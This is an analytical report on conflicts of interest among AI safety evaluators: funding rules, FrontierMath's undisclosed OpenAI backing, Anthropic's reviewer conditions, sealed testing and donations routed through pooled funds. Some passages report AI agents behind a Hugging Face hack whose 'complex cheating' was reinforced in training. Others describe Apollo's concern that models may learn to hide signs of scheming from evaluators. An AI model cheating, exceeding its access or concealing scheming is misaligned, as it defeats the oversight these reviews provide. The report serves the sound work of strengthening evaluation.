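| Epoch AI | Accepts paid work | Names donors of $70,000 or more |
| FAR.AI | At most 10% of revenue | No published policy in March 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | Not covered here | No published policy in March 2026 |
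| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Not covered here | No published policy in March 2026 |

When an organisation has no published policy, outsiders cannot tell whether it takes such gifts. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has detailed rules for other kinds of money. Its *We are committed to transparency* applies the 10% cap to developers and to charities acting on their behalf. FAR.AI may delay a paper to prevent clear safety harms, but not to protect a company from competitors. However, it signs confidentiality agreements and often cannot discuss its tests of unreleased models.

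### FrontierMath

Epoch's reliance on disclosure had already failed once. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems kept private so that AI companies could not train models on the answers. OpenAI had commissioned the work. Epoch did not disclose this publicly until 20 December, according to AINews' *Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath*. OpenAI used FrontierMath to show off its forthcoming o3 model.

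Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Epoch told only those who asked. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that its agreement with OpenAI, the funder, had barred it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and there is no good evidence that it trained on them. But a company that can see the questions could also use them to choose between versions of a model, which would raise its score without training on the answers. This made comparisons between OpenAI's models and other companies' models harder to trust.

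Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) conceded both problems. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, promised that it would tell all contributors about funding, name the funders whenever it released a benchmark, keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. These promises address secrecy and unequal access, but companies can still choose which benchmarks to fund. Epoch has since found charitable money for some of this work, including a pilot of unsolved problems funded by Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI remains a customer and in 2026 paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data.

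### Anthropic's conditions for reviewers

A 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy limits whom the company may choose to review its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers should have reasons to be candid, so their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

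These conditions would have ruled out some of the close ties that were common in AI safety's early years. They don't cover a reviewer's donors, so an evaluator funded entirely by gifts from Anthropic employees could comply with the explicit ban, although Anthropic might still reject it as unlikely to be candid.

Anthropic picks the reviewers, but since April 2026 its choice has needed approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of Anthropic's board. The trust can also request a review, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy (Anthropic 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 risk report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, under an arrangement that let Anthropic block publication.

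Otherwise a review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. A model meets it when Anthropic concludes that AI has sped up research beyond a set threshold. METR and Anthropic have disagreed about how fast that research is moving, so whether outside review is compulsory depends partly on Anthropic's own answer to a disputed question.

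From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The companies will still hire their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits. Brundage has suggested letting them "pay but not select" their auditors, or having the industry pay into a common fund. Either change would give auditors less reason to please a company in the hope of being hired again.

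### Access and jobs

A ban on company money cannot force a company to give outside researchers access. MINT Research notes that OpenAI's agreement with the investigators of the Hugging Face hack did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. On the day the investigators published, OpenAI disclosed that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that this behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what may be the most important part of the explanation.

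Bak-Coleman and colleagues quote the academic whom Meta and its university partners had asked to oversee their joint research, who called this "independence by permission". They also explain why registered reports, a well-regarded remedy for unpublished results, may not work. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and promises to publish whatever the study finds. But a company that already has the data can check the result first, and propose the study only if it likes the result.

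Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their makers, wants outside assessors to examine how a model was trained, including unfinished versions of it and how the developer reacted to warning signs. Apollo hopes to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in convincing people they are needed. But its argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo. A model could show signs of scheming halfway through training and learn to hide them by the end, and a test of the finished model would then miss them.

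Better technology can block one way for a company to influence a test but leave another open. In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a sealed part of a computer, where Google could not read the questions and AVERI could not copy the model. This stops a company from preparing for the test, a concern similar to the one about FrontierMath. But the engineers could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the seal was intact. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score.

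The prospect of a job can also make reviewers dependent on AI companies, though less visibly. Barnes wrote that METR hires people who might otherwise work at frontier AI companies and competes with those companies on pay. A researcher who reviews Anthropic this year may want to work there next year, or may have friends there. Anthropic's minimum conditions don't cover job prospects or require a waiting period before a reviewer joins the company. A long waiting period would have a drawback, because few people understand these models well enough to review them, and many of them learned to do so at the companies. Brundage, for example, can design a better audit of OpenAI because he used to work there.

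### From an employee's shares to an evaluator

Suppose a long-serving Anthropic employee gives $1 million in shares to charity. The company's three-to-one match for such employees is real, but the other numbers in this example are invented.

1. She puts her shares in a donor-advised fund. Anthropic adds $3 million in shares, which in this example go into the same account. The firm that runs the account now owns them, sells them and waits for her advice.
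2. On her advice, the firm sends the $4 million to a pooled fund for AI safety, which already has $36 million from other donors.
3. The pooled fund's managers decide to give $10 million to an evaluator with a budget of $40 million.
4. The evaluator reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports.

The employee and her company contributed a tenth of the pooled fund, so about $1 million of the evaluator's grant, or 2.5% of the evaluator's budget, can be traced to them. Of that, $750,000 was originally Anthropic's. The evaluator could still truthfully say that no AI company had ever sent it money.

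The outcome would be different if she skipped the pooled fund and advised the donor-advised fund to pay the evaluator directly:

| Rule, if the evaluator or fund had it | Paid directly on her advice | Paid by the pooled fund's managers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's ban on employees' gifts | Forbidden, if the evaluator learns who gave the advice | Probably allowed, because she did not choose the evaluator |
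| METR's refusal of company money | Might cover the match | Probably does not apply |
| Anthropic's ban on reviewers with a financial interest | Allowed, because cash is not a stake in Anthropic | Allowed |
| Epoch's list of large donors | Would probably show her name | Would show only the pooled fund's name |
| Coefficient Giving's limits on staff investments | Do not apply | Apply to the managers' own trading, not to donors |

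METR's ban on direct gifts from employees of frontier companies depends partly on donors' honesty. *Why donate?* recommends giving through the website every.org, which passes donations on in batches, and warns those employees on the same page that METR cannot take their donations. METR does not refuse pooled money in general, and it thanks the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, two organisations that advise donors. Coefficient Giving, which also runs pooled funds, forbids its staff to trade shares on a restricted list. This rule keeps grantmakers from profiting personally from a grant, but it does not restrict where the fund's money comes from.

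Pooling does weaken the employee's influence. She cannot punish the evaluator for a harsh review by cutting off its grant, and she may never learn that she helped fund the evaluator. But if the managers hope for another $4 million next year, they have a reason to avoid grantees that her colleagues dislike. They can act on it without her asking, so industrial selection can still happen through them.

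A pooled fund could publish what percentage of its money comes from AI companies and their staff without naming anyone. Evaluators could then calculate their exposure, as in the example, and set a limit on it. Promising to keep her money away from evaluators would achieve much less, because the managers could spend her $4 million on university research and move $4 million of other donors' money from universities to the evaluator. The evaluator would then be just as dependent on gifts like hers.
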